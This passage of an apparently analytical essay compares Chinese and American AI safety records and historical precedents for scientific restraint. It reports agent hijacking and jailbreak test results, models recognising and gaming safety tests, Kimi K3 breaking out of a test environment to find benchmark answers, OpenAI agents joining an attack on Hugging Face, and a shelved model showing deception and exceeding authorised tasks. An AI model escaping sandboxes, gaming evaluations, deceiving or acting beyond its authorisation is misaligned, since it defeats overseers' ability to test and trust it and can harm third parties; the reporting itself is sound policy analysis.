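| xAI | US | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The risk assessment grade covers how a company tests its models for dangerous abilities and whether it lets outsiders test them. The existential safety grade covers the company's plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

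Three American laboratories rank highest by a wide margin, which partly supports the idea that Chinese companies take less care. But Elon Musk's xAI ranks below Z.ai and Alibaba, and Mistral, which is subject to the European Union's AI law, ranks last.

A safety framework is a company's public plan stating which dangerous capabilities it will test for, what results would be too dangerous, and what it would do in response. All five American companies had published one, but Mistral and the three Chinese companies had not. The panel thought the Chinese companies left too much to government guidance, and called this "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI.

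Part of the difference is custom, since a company that answers mainly to regulators has less reason to publish a voluntary plan. The institute gave its graders a guide to Chinese regulation for this reason, but it concedes that poor safety work is hard to tell from poor disclosure in its evidence. Some of its indicators measure only openness, such as whether a company returned the questionnaire, which Z.ai did and Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't. Another indicator is whether the company endorsed the 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, which has more to do with its politics than with its testing. An F for risk assessment is therefore good evidence that a Chinese company publishes little about its tests, but weaker evidence that it doesn't run them.

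At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies from several countries, including China, promised to publish safety frameworks. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled their commitments, though compliance elsewhere was patchy too. Chinese companies also made a separate set of commitments at home, but DeepSeek was missing from the second round. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab did better, publishing a strategy for reducing risks and the results of its own tests.

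Some of the criticism of Chinese models comes from inside China. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that follows Chinese AI safety work, reported in *AI Safety in China #24* that a state-linked think tank had tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The think tank also discussed loss of control, but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* adds that a state-backed testing institution had since extended its safety benchmark to frontier risks. In July 2026 Concordia launched a new version of its own platform for monitoring those risks, according to its newsletter *AI Safety in China*. Bodies close to the state would not be publishing unflattering results about Chinese models if China simply ignored the dangers, but these results don't show whether the laboratories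 change anything in response.

### How Chinese models do in outside tests

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US Commerce Department, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes the comparison.

When CAISI's staff used a common jailbreaking technique to get models to ignore their safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. The staff also tried to hijack AI agents by giving them instructions meant to divert them from their users' tasks. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents built on the American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents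 sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away their users' login details.

CAISI had a stake in the results. The White House had directed it to evaluate Chinese models in the AI Action Plan, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick welcomed the results as proof that "American AI dominates". All four American models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that later topped the safety index, so including one from xAI might have made the American average worse. Still, the gap between 94 and 8 per cent is too large for the choice of models to explain.

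Later Chinese models have done better on some of this. CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in 2026 and found it apparently more robust against hijacking and jailbreaking than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. But GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks. CAISI also pointed out that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can get around its safeguards, however robust.

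CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), examined both questions when they tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, a few days before the company was due to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main tests. In one, K3 had to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. It never took full control of a target, while the strongest models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

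In the other test, K3 attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best models did so in six or seven. The network had no defenders, so even the successful run shows only that K3 could break into a small and badly protected system.

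K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, so the scores don't measure how often the public versions would have refused. The scores do show that K3 was less dangerous than the American models once someone had got past the safeguards, though getting past K3's would have been much easier.

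Tests like these are becoming harder to interpret. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models. The reasoning of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, included a remark that the test scenario was probably fictional. Whether Chinese or American, a model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently with customers.

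### How Moonshot trimmed Kimi's hacking skills

In October 2026 Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, a version of K3 with much more training. The company had deliberately made it worse at hacking before publishing the weights. K3 had embarrassed Moonshot in August, when the American security firm Frontier Security reported that the model had broken out of a British government testing environment while looking for a benchmark's answers online (The Straits Times, *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns*, 2026).

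According to the fullest account, Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot noticed that its model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general data used in the middle of training and to security exercises among the tasks the model later practised by trial and error.

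Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the ordinary programming tasks. To measure the effect, it also trained a version that kept the security material and gave both versions the same in-house test. Each had to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in widely used software such as the Linux kernel. The software's usual protections were switched on, and each version had up to three attempts per task.

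| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The figures for K3 and for DeepSeek's rival open model come from Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The cuts to the model's hacking skills doubled the share of tasks it failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But the extra training had raised its score by 57 points, and the cuts removed fewer than ten of those points. Most of the skill remains after the lessons labelled "security" are removed, because understanding how a large program works also means understanding a good deal about how to break it.

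Moonshot said it did not want an open model to push the limits of what AI can do in cyberattacks, and that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open models help defenders, for example when they check old code that nobody has the money to review.

On 8 December, after the weights had come out, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) let outsiders check Moonshot's account of its position. On three new simulated networks, K3.1 Pro did about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5, released in June, and was the first open-weight model to reach that level. Neither model completed the hardest network. K3.1 Pro came out four months after Mythos 5, so Moonshot's account was roughly right.

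However, Moonshot's rule compares only what models can do. Anthropic can also refuse a suspicious customer, and it added safeguards when it released a model of the same class to the general public. Moonshot has no such control over weights that people have already downloaded.

Even so, Moonshot, a Chinese company, gave up some of its model's ability for safety and published the figures, including the unimpressive ones. Maier calls this a "rare with-and-without comparison" that other developers could be asked to repeat. Moonshot may have wanted to look responsible while Washington was accusing it of using banned chips, but American companies also have commercial reasons for their safety announcements. If DeepSeek's score on Moonshot's test is right, K3.1 Pro was also slightly weaker at release than a domestic rival that people could already download, which would be unexpected from a company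 that cared only about winning.

### American laboratories by the same standard

By September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all confirmed that their models had entered real organisations' systems during tests. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test would be scored, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by the evaluator METR. Anthropic's staff had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

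These are failures of safety oversight at the companies with the highest grades for it. The panel finished collecting evidence in early June, so it could not take them into account. K3's escape was the same type of failure. Judging by the public record, the American incidents did more harm.

However, the public record makes laboratories that hide accidents look safer than those that disclose them. METR could investigate the Hugging Face attack and publish its findings, and Anthropic described its own incidents. These American incidents are evidence of carelessness, but outsiders cannot tell from the lack of a similar Chinese list whether Chinese laboratories have been careful or have concealed accidents.

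While accidents of this kind can happen to careful people, some companies have deliberately lowered their own standards. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to stop unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause with a promise to consider pausing, depending partly on what its competitors were doing. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements if rivals don't meet similar ones.

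The race argument has already changed how American laboratories behave, even though no foreign laboratory has overtaken them. The clauses also cover American competitors, so Anthropic could relax its rules because of OpenAI, and OpenAI could then cite Anthropic's change to justify relaxing its own. Amodei later promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely, but this does not restore the old commitment, because the company would decide for itself when that point had come.

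The panel also found almost no independent review of the companies' safety evaluations, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI paid some of the outsiders who tested their models. OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had been using the model widely for some time before outsiders finished testing it. The delay matters because the Hugging Face attack began during a company's own evaluation, not with a customer.

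In the autumn, the two leading companies gave outside evaluators more access. Anthropic gave six METR staff the inside access that Amodei had proposed, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI gave similar access to four organisations, including METR. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) explains that they publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Nobody yet knows how either company will react to a damaging report.

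OpenAI also shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September. It had been due for release in October but fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) mentions more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. This is the best evidence that an American laboratory's internal tests can stop a product, and OpenAI went without the model while its rivals kept selling theirs. Outsiders learned the details from The Wall Street Journal, whose reporters would be much less likely to learn of a similar decision in Hangzhou.

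### Military rules on paper

Even military programmes, which look like the strongest case for the claim that foreign AI escapes review, are subject to at least one kind of review. China's civilian ethics rules leave it unclear whether they cover military work, but Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a country that develops a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use. China and Russia are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but the Pentagon's own rules require legal reviews.

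The Pentagon has published the most detailed procedure of the three. The 2023 version of its directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but does not define "appropriate". Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development formally begins and again before troops receive them. The directive exempts weapons that attack only targets a person has selected from this review, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it in cases of urgent military need.

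China told United Nations talks in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them so narrowly that few weapons would qualify. The definition covered only weapons that nobody could stop once they had started, so a drone with an off switch would not be banned. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, China also called for weapons to remain under human control, but it has not published a procedure comparable to the Pentagon's.

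Russia accepts in principle that people should control weapons, but this commits it to very little. At the same talks, it argued that each state should decide for itself how to exercise that control and that no new law is needed.

On paper, the American review procedures are the strongest of the three. All three countries keep most reviews of individual weapons secret, so outsiders can compare only the procedures, and only one country's are available in any detail.

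### Maven and the strike on Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and the war showed how little people can learn about a military's practice from a good procedure. Maven, a Pentagon system that runs on Palantir software, combines satellite images and other intelligence and suggests targets to officers. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

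Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so the public doesn't know whether Maven picked out the school, whether an officer overrode a warning, or whether the same mistake would have happened without AI.

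Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. When pressed, Amodei admitted that he did not know how the military had used it. According to the Future of Life Institute, he maintained that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a person had made the final decision.

That may well be true, and it shows how little the rule requires. A thousand targets in a day is one every minute and a half. Many officers can work at once, so each target may have received more time, but someone who approves a strike after glancing at an old photograph has still made the final decision. The strikes would also comply with the American directive on this point, since its senior review is for weapons that choose their own targets. The reported failures concern what the person deciding knew and whether anyone listened to warnings, but the rule covers only who decides.

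### Recklessness and secrecy

If the press reports are right, Minab is evidence of American recklessness, because people had warnings and went ahead. The public has no comparable evidence about China, partly because China has not fought a war with these systems and partly because Chinese reporters could not safely publish what officials told them about a bombed school. Any comparison of the two armies is therefore limited by how little is known about Chinese practice, while American mistakes sometimes become public.

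Little information has come out of China, but *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (CSET, 2024) found that Chinese defence experts had worried in their own journals that military AI would be unreliable and that soldiers could not trust it. Groen gave much the same reason for testing American systems. But journal articles do not bind Chinese commanders, and a general preparing for a war over Taiwan might ignore them.

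American officials accuse DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba of supporting China's military, which Z.ai and Alibaba deny. Even if the accusation is true, working for one's own armed forces is not a sign of carelessness, and American companies have openly done the same. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta reversed their bans on military use, and xAI offered its models "without ideological constraints".

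A clearer difference is that an American company can refuse its military's demands. Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans, and it lost the contract. A Chinese company that publicly refused its army would be taking a much greater risk. This supports Chaillan's remark that Chinese companies have to work with their government, although the Pentagon could still turn to suppliers with fewer objections.

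More is known about what Russia does in practice than about what China does, because Russia is at war. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that could search for and choose targets by itself. Ukraine has an interest in making Russian weapons sound lawless, but if the description is accurate, Russia has deployed the kind of weapon that Flournoy feared China would build. Ukrainian engineers have also built drones that can finish an attack without a pilot.

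But a drone like the V2U doesn't need a frontier model. Software that recognises a truck can run on a computer that fits inside the drone, so a pause in training the largest models would not stop American engineers from building a similar drone. Maven, which reportedly used a frontier model, could keep using the version it already had.

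## What happened when the same argument was made about biology and weapons

When governments and scientists have held back from dangerous work in the past, people have warned that a rival would carry on, and those warnings have a mixed record. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme while signing a treaty that banned it, but the South Korean lead in stem-cell research that alarmed Americans in 2005 turned out to be a fraud. The useful questions in each case are who made the prediction, whether the rival went ahead, what it gained, and what happened to the restraint.

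### The nuclear test moratorium

In the autumn of 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while their diplomats negotiated a ban in Geneva. They did so without a treaty or inspections. Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped design the American hydrogen bomb, opposed a ban partly because he expected the Soviet Union to cheat, perhaps by setting off bombs in large underground caverns to muffle the explosions.

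The Soviet Union did resume testing, but openly, announcing its decision on 30 August 1961 and exploding a bomb two days later. By early November it had carried out more than 50 tests, including the largest explosion people have ever set off. A series of that size takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers must have been getting ready while the diplomats were still talking.

By then both sides' promises not to test were weak. President Eisenhower had announced at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume testing if it gave notice. Soviet leaders had said they would not test unless the West did, and France, which had never joined the moratorium, had since exploded four bombs. The American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos had carried out about 35 secret experiments with nuclear yields so small that officials did not count them as tests.

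The Soviet Union gained a head start of several months. The United States was testing underground again within about two weeks, but it was not ready to test in the atmosphere until April 1962. President Kennedy still said that America would not trade military places with any other country. He ruled out another moratorium without inspections, but in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty against tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the others' tests from a distance.

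A pause in AI training could end in the same way. A laboratory that stops training still has its data centres, its engineers and its plans for the next model. If one side quietly prepares to restart while the other moves its staff to different work, the first gains a lead of a few months and doesn't break the agreement until the day it resumes training. The side that intends to keep its word can reduce this danger by staying ready to resume too.

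### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The best precedent for distrusting a rival is the Soviet biological weapons programme. President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in November 1969, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff had wanted to keep the ability to retaliate with them. Britain had already proposed a treaty to ban such weapons. Leitenberg (2014) explains in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the United States and the Soviet Union removed the inspections from the British draft. All three countries signed the treaty in April 1972. A few months earlier, the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee had approved a massive expansion of the Soviet programme.

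The Soviet biological weapons programme grew to 40 or 50 sites, some run by Biopreparat, an organisation that looked civilian. Seven or eight plants were ready to start making germs by the thousand tons within a year of an order. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 kinds of agent and the means of delivering them. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls the programme by far the largest and most sophisticated of its type.

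Western governments learned how big the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after the director of one of its main laboratories defected to Britain in October 1989. American and British leaders and officials then pressed Moscow about it as many as fifteen times in just over a year. Mikhail Gorbachev, who knew about the programme, repeatedly denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 and promised to abolish it, but Russia let the talks on inspections collapse. When Leitenberg wrote, three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

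The Soviet Union cheated from the beginning, on a huge scale, and its leaders lied about it. How much it gained is less clear. Its aircraft could have delivered the weapons to Alaska but not to the rest of the mainland United States, and Leitenberg found no evidence of a biological warhead for its long-range missiles. The stockpiles consisted of ordinary strains, despite years of work on genetic modification. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a weapons plant in Sverdlovsk after a filter failed, killing between 60 and 100 Soviet citizens, according to The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'*.

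The United States did not restart its own programme in response, and the treaty is still in force. The country maintained its restraint because it had given up little. It had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and had never thought biological weapons very useful in war. It would find restraint much harder with AI, which it wants for its army and its economy.

The Americans also unintentionally helped their rival. Leitenberg found that almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed one that the United States had already begun, and that the Pentagon had carelessly published technical details of its germ-filled bomblets. Until 1971, before the treaty, American agencies also used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its programme after 1969. After interviewing former Soviet officials, Leitenberg concluded that this deception had not affected the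 Soviet decision to cheat, so the case is weak evidence that American talk of a race provokes one.

### The recombinant DNA pause

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared they might turn a harmless gut bacterium into one that resisted antibiotics or caused cancer. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other American scientists published a letter in the journal Science asking colleagues everywhere to stop certain experiments until a conference had assessed the risks. Many protested, but the moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

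About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, in February 1975. They had little data, and some prominent participants wanted no restrictions, but the conference decided that recombinant DNA research could resume under strict guidelines. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, credits the result partly to openness. Journalists made up more than a tenth of those attending, and the people asking for the pause would have to stop their own experiments. Scientists have since carried out hundreds of millions of these experiments without any documented harm to public health.

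Berg's account mentions no foreign rival that people expected to ignore the pause. The pause could be called "universally observed" only among scientists whose work others could see. The Soviet Union was then starting to apply molecular genetics to weapons, in laboratories that nobody from Asilomar could visit. It is unknown whether anyone there did the forbidden experiments during those months. Critics later complained that the conference had ignored biological warfare, and Berg replied that it had to concentrate on the immediate risks to health and the environment.

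Researchers began to compete once there was money to be made. In 1978, two American teams were trying to make bacteria produce human insulin. Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard wanted to use natural human DNA, for which American rules required the strictest containment, so it took the work to Porton Down, a British military laboratory. There it discovered that it had cloned rat insulin by mistake. The company Genentech used DNA that chemists had built from scratch, which the rules treated more leniently. The rules did lead one team to take its research abroad, as opponents of an AI pause predict, but Genentech found a lawful way to work in the United States and succeeded first.

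### Stem cells and the fear of losing a field

On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can grow into any tissue in the body. Scientists could spend federal money only on cell lines that already existed, because making new ones meant destroying embryos. Private and state money could still pay for research on other lines. The limit closely resembles the kind of restriction that the ethics version of the race argument is about, because it was meant to respect embryos rather than to prevent an accident.

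Many American scientists predicted that the country would lose embryonic stem cell research to places with fewer objections, such as Britain and Singapore. Roger Pedersen, a well-known researcher, left San Francisco for Cambridge in 2001. The fear seemed justified when Hwang Woo-suk of Seoul National University announced in 2004 and 2005 that his team had cloned human embryos and taken stem cells from them. Investigators later found that he had faked the results. He had also breached research ethics by using eggs from junior members of his team, and had still produced no stem cells from cloned embryos.

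The limit did hold back American laboratories, which published less on these cells than expected from their strength in other areas of biology. But California voters approved $3 billion for the research in 2004, and in 2010 doctors in Atlanta were the first to treat a patient with cells grown from embryonic stem cells. The biggest advance came from Japan, where Shinya Yamanaka turned adult cells into cells very similar to embryonic stem cells without using embryos.

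President Obama lifted most of the limit in 2009. Congress has kept an older one, which *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) describes as a ban on spending federal money to create or destroy human embryos for research. People had feared that the United States would lose the field, but it lost only a modest amount of ground, and a change of president was enough to end the policy that caused the loss.

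### The CRISPR trials and "Sputnik 2.0"

On 28 October 2016, a team led by the oncologist Lu You in Chengdu became the first to inject a person with cells edited using CRISPR, a tool for changing genes. The patient had aggressive lung cancer, and the team had disabled a gene called PD-1 in immune cells to help the cells attack the tumour. Carl June, who was working towards a similar trial at the University of Pennsylvania, predicted "Sputnik 2.0", a duel between China and the United States over biomedical progress.

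Fortune (2016) presented June's phrase as a hope that rivalry would be good for the field, though the phrase itself suggests panic. The Chinese team had gone through ethics review and obtained approval in July, Krisch reports in *First CRISPR Clinical Trial Commences*. According to Fortune, the team had planned to start in August but needed more time to grow the cells. The American trial also won regulatory clearance that year, but its first patients did not receive their cells until about 2019.

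That is a lag of more than two years. Yet June's team published its results first, two months before the full report on the 22-patient Chinese trial (Jakobsen, 2020, *First Chinese CRISPR gene therapy trial demonstrates safety*). In December 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration approved its first CRISPR treatment, for sickle cell disease, from one company in Boston and another with roots in Switzerland. By then China had registered more than 20 of the world's 80 or so CRISPR trials. Starting first had given China experience and headlines, but it had not prevented others from competing.

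### He Jiankui

In 2015, Huang Junjiu's team in Guangzhou edited human embryos in the laboratory for the first time. The embryos could not have developed into babies, but most Western scientists disapproved, and people abroad widely thought China's rules were too lenient. But within five years scientists had published more than ten papers on editing embryos, and Zou and colleagues write that the work is no longer controversial in many countries. Nearly everyone still agreed that nobody should start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

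#### The experiment and the forged approval

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, used gene-edited embryos to start pregnancies anyway. Between March 2017 and November 2018 he recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. His team implanted embryos after using CRISPR to alter their CCR5 gene, which makes a protein that HIV uses to enter immune cells. Two women became pregnant and had three babies between them. He announced the first two, twin girls, on YouTube on 25 November 2018.

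The children did not need the procedure. *Making sense of it all* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2021) explains that washing the father's sperm before fertilisation prevents him from passing on HIV, and that the team had washed it. The consent form called the project "AIDS Vaccine Research". The editing also did not work as intended. Neither twin had the exact change that makes some people naturally resistant to HIV, and the team's data showed unplanned changes elsewhere in their DNA.

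In a manuscript about the experiment, He Jiankui wrote that the ethics committee of a private maternity hospital in Shenzhen had approved it in March 2017. The hospital denied reviewing it and claimed that somebody had forged the signatures, according to *Ethical considerations of gene editing and genetic selection*. Prosecutors later showed that the team had fabricated the approval certificate. Because Chinese rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment, the team also had healthy people take the men's blood tests. It probably didn't tell many of the doctors and technicians what it was doing.

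#### The reaction in China

The website of the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, celebrated He Jiankui's CRISPR baby experiment as "a historical breakthrough", then deleted the article as criticism mounted. In an open letter, 122 scientists, most of them at Chinese institutions, called the experiment "crazy" and unfair to the many colleagues who followed ethical rules. They asked the authorities to investigate and to pass laws on gene editing. Quartz's *More than 100 Chinese scientists have condemned the CRISPR baby experiment* has a translation. Two days after the announcement, Shepherd and Ruwitch (2018) reported in *Scientists, officials in China abhor gene editing that geneticist claims* that Chinese officials had also denounced He's claims.

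On 30 December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. One colleague received two years and another a suspended 18-month sentence, according to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019). MIT Technology Review's *He Jiankui faces three years in prison for CRISPR babies* (2019) reports that He Jiankui also received a lifetime ban from reproductive medicine.

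The crime was practising medicine without a licence. Ethical guidelines from 2003 forbade implanting an edited embryo, but they were not binding and carried no prison sentence. In 2020, Chinese legislators added an article to the Civil Code requiring that research on human genes and embryos not endanger health or offend ethics. They also made implanting an edited embryo a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison. *Governance of Heritable Human Gene Editing World-Wide and Beyond* dates the criminal amendment from 1 March 2021. The case also helped bring about the wider system of ethics review that now covers AI.

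#### Evidence for both sides

People who distrust Chinese oversight can point to how easily He Jiankui evaded it. A forged certificate was enough, and the authorities acted only after he had publicly announced his experiment. The state had also encouraged him for years. He belonged to its main programme for recruiting scientific talent, and state television had broadcast a feature about his gene-sequencing machine. Chen and colleagues argue that China's permissive rules and its enthusiasm for "world firsts" helped produce the experiment. They add that some Chinese ethics committees existed only as a formality or gave way to official pressure.

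People who defend Chinese oversight can reply that He Jiankui would not have needed to forge an ethics approval if a real one had been easy to get. His profession condemned him at once, and his government imprisoned him and tightened the law. His plans stayed secret partly because the scientists he told about them, most of whom were abroad, did not make them public. Westerners have also broken ethical rules in China. *Analysis of ethics dumping and proposed solutions* describes a 2008 study in which a researcher from Tufts University in Massachusetts tested genetically modified rice on schoolchildren in Hunan without informed consent.

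Both sides are partly right, because the case shows that Chinese rules could fail to stop a determined scientist and that the Chinese state did not want to lead the world in gene-edited babies. But Beijing had little to gain from three babies and much embarrassment to avoid. If a Chinese laboratory skipped its ethics review and produced the world's best AI model, the government would lose much more by punishing it.

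#### A death in Shanghai

A more recent case tested the reforms. In July 2023 the parents of a girl with a rare developmental disorder asked the neuroscientist Qiu Zilong to design a gene-editing treatment for her brain. The ethics committee at Shanghai's Xinhua Hospital thought the safety evidence was insufficient and asked for more, but approved the trial in January 2025 without receiving it. The girl was given the injection on 24 March and died a week later, aged six.

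The committee stopped the study, and the hospital paid a modest fine. Qiu's team published a paper in Nature in February 2026 that did not mention the girl's death. The death became public only in July, when Science and Retraction Watch reported it. CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing* (2026) summarises their reporting. The hospital had used a provision that does not require approval from national regulators.

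In November, Shanghai's government published its findings, which Yicai's *上海公布“交大医学院基因编辑研究事件”调查结果* (2026) reproduces in full. Qiu's team had not told the doctor in charge of the trial about warning signs in the monkey tests. The family had contributed more than 5 million yuan to the research, and team members had accepted about a million more in cash and gifts. The Straits Times' *China fires researchers after child dies in gene-editing trial* (2026) reported that Qiu and a colleague lost their jobs. The head of the ethics committee received a serious warning from the party.

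In 2018 a neuroscientist called Qiu Zilong, apparently the same man, criticised He Jiankui for experimenting on people without proving that the method was safe, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese scientists condemn ‘crazy’ and ‘unethical’ gene-editing experiment*. This time a real committee approved the trial without the evidence it had asked for, so nobody had to forge anything. That failure is more worrying for AI than forgery, because an AI committee may also have to decide whether to insist on a test that its employer would rather not wait for.

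The lax review did not produce a useful lead either. In February 2025, a month before the girl's injection, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby boy with a gene-editing drug made for him alone, and his condition improved. The Food and Drug Administration had approved it in a week, which shows that a careful regulator can be quick. The comparison is unfair to the Shanghai team in one respect, because the boy's disease affected the liver, which is much easier to reach than the brain.

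### The outcomes compared

| Restraint | Who expected a rival to ignore it | Did the rival go ahead? | What it gained | What happened to the restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61 | Teller and other opponents of a ban | Yes, openly, after almost three years | Some months of test data, but no overall lead | It collapsed; a narrower treaty followed in 1963 |
| Biological weapons treaty, 1972 | The Joint Chiefs wanted to be able to retaliate | Yes, secretly, from the start | A large arsenal with limited reach | The United States kept to it, and the treaty survives |
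| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974–75 | Nobody in Berg's account | No known breach | Nothing known | Safety guidelines replaced it |
| US stem-cell funding limits, 2001 | Many American scientists | Yes, lawfully, though South Korea's main results were fake | Some ground in research | Obama lifted most of them in 2009 |
| US review of CRISPR cancer trials, 2016 | June, who expected a duel | Yes, with ethics approval | The first patient, but not the first published results | It stayed in place |
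| Ban on gene-edited babies, 2018 | Foreign critics of China's lenient rules | One scientist did, by fraud | No medical benefit, and a prison sentence | China made it stricter |

People who predicted that rivals would go ahead were often right, but their predictions about the consequences were less reliable. None of these rivals won a lasting advantage, and only the test moratorium collapsed because a rival had gone ahead. Very little of what the rivals gained came from skipping ethics review. The Soviet Union gained by breaking a treaty, and the Chengdu team gained by starting early with its committee's approval. The work that did break research ethics rules led to fake stem cells, a failed edit and the death of a child.

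### How AI differs

AI offers much larger commercial rewards than any of these technologies did at the time. When Berg and his colleagues called for their pause, there was almost no genetic engineering industry to object. Berg doubted that another Asilomar could settle disputes involving "economic self-interest" or deeply held values, and disputes over AI involve both. A company that delays a model can lose customers within weeks, a pressure governments did not face when they gave up biological weapons.

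AI developers also learn much faster whether something has worked. Lu You's team injected its first patient in 2016 and published its full results in 2020. An AI laboratory can often try a new training method on a small model and measure the effect within days. A rival that ignored a limit could therefore build on its first success several times before the others agreed on a response, and they might not have the long interval in which the American CRISPR researchers caught up.

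Perhaps the most important difference is that people do not agree on what AI developers should be forbidden to do. He Jiankui's colleagues could condemn him within days because they all knew which line he had crossed. Zou and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 96 countries that found none allowed gene-edited babies and 70 had clear policies against them. By contrast, training a larger AI model looks like ordinary work, and Moonshot's experience with Kimi shows that a model can become good at hacking without anyone trying to teach it. A Chinese engineer who ignored an American limit on training would probably be considered a hero at home.

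All three differences make the biological cases look too reassuring. On the other hand, many people who want a pause fear that advanced AI would escape its makers' control, and a rival gains nothing from a weapon it cannot control. The Sverdlovsk leak is a small example of a programme harming its own country. But the Soviet government covered up the leak and kept the programme going, so a frightening accident would not necessarily persuade a government to stop.

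### What the famous cases leave out

These six cases are not a representative sample, so they can't be used to estimate odds. They are famous because something dramatic happened, such as a broken promise or a scandal. Scientists must often have decided against an experiment that nobody elsewhere did either, but such decisions leave historians little to write about, so the list probably contains too many rivals who went ahead.

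The list also leaves out anyone who cheated without getting caught. The world knows about He Jiankui because he posted a video, and about the girl in Shanghai because her parents talked to reporters. A historian making the same list in 1978, the year before the Sverdlovsk leak, might well have counted the biological weapons treaty as a success.

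## How large the American lead is and what a slowdown would cost

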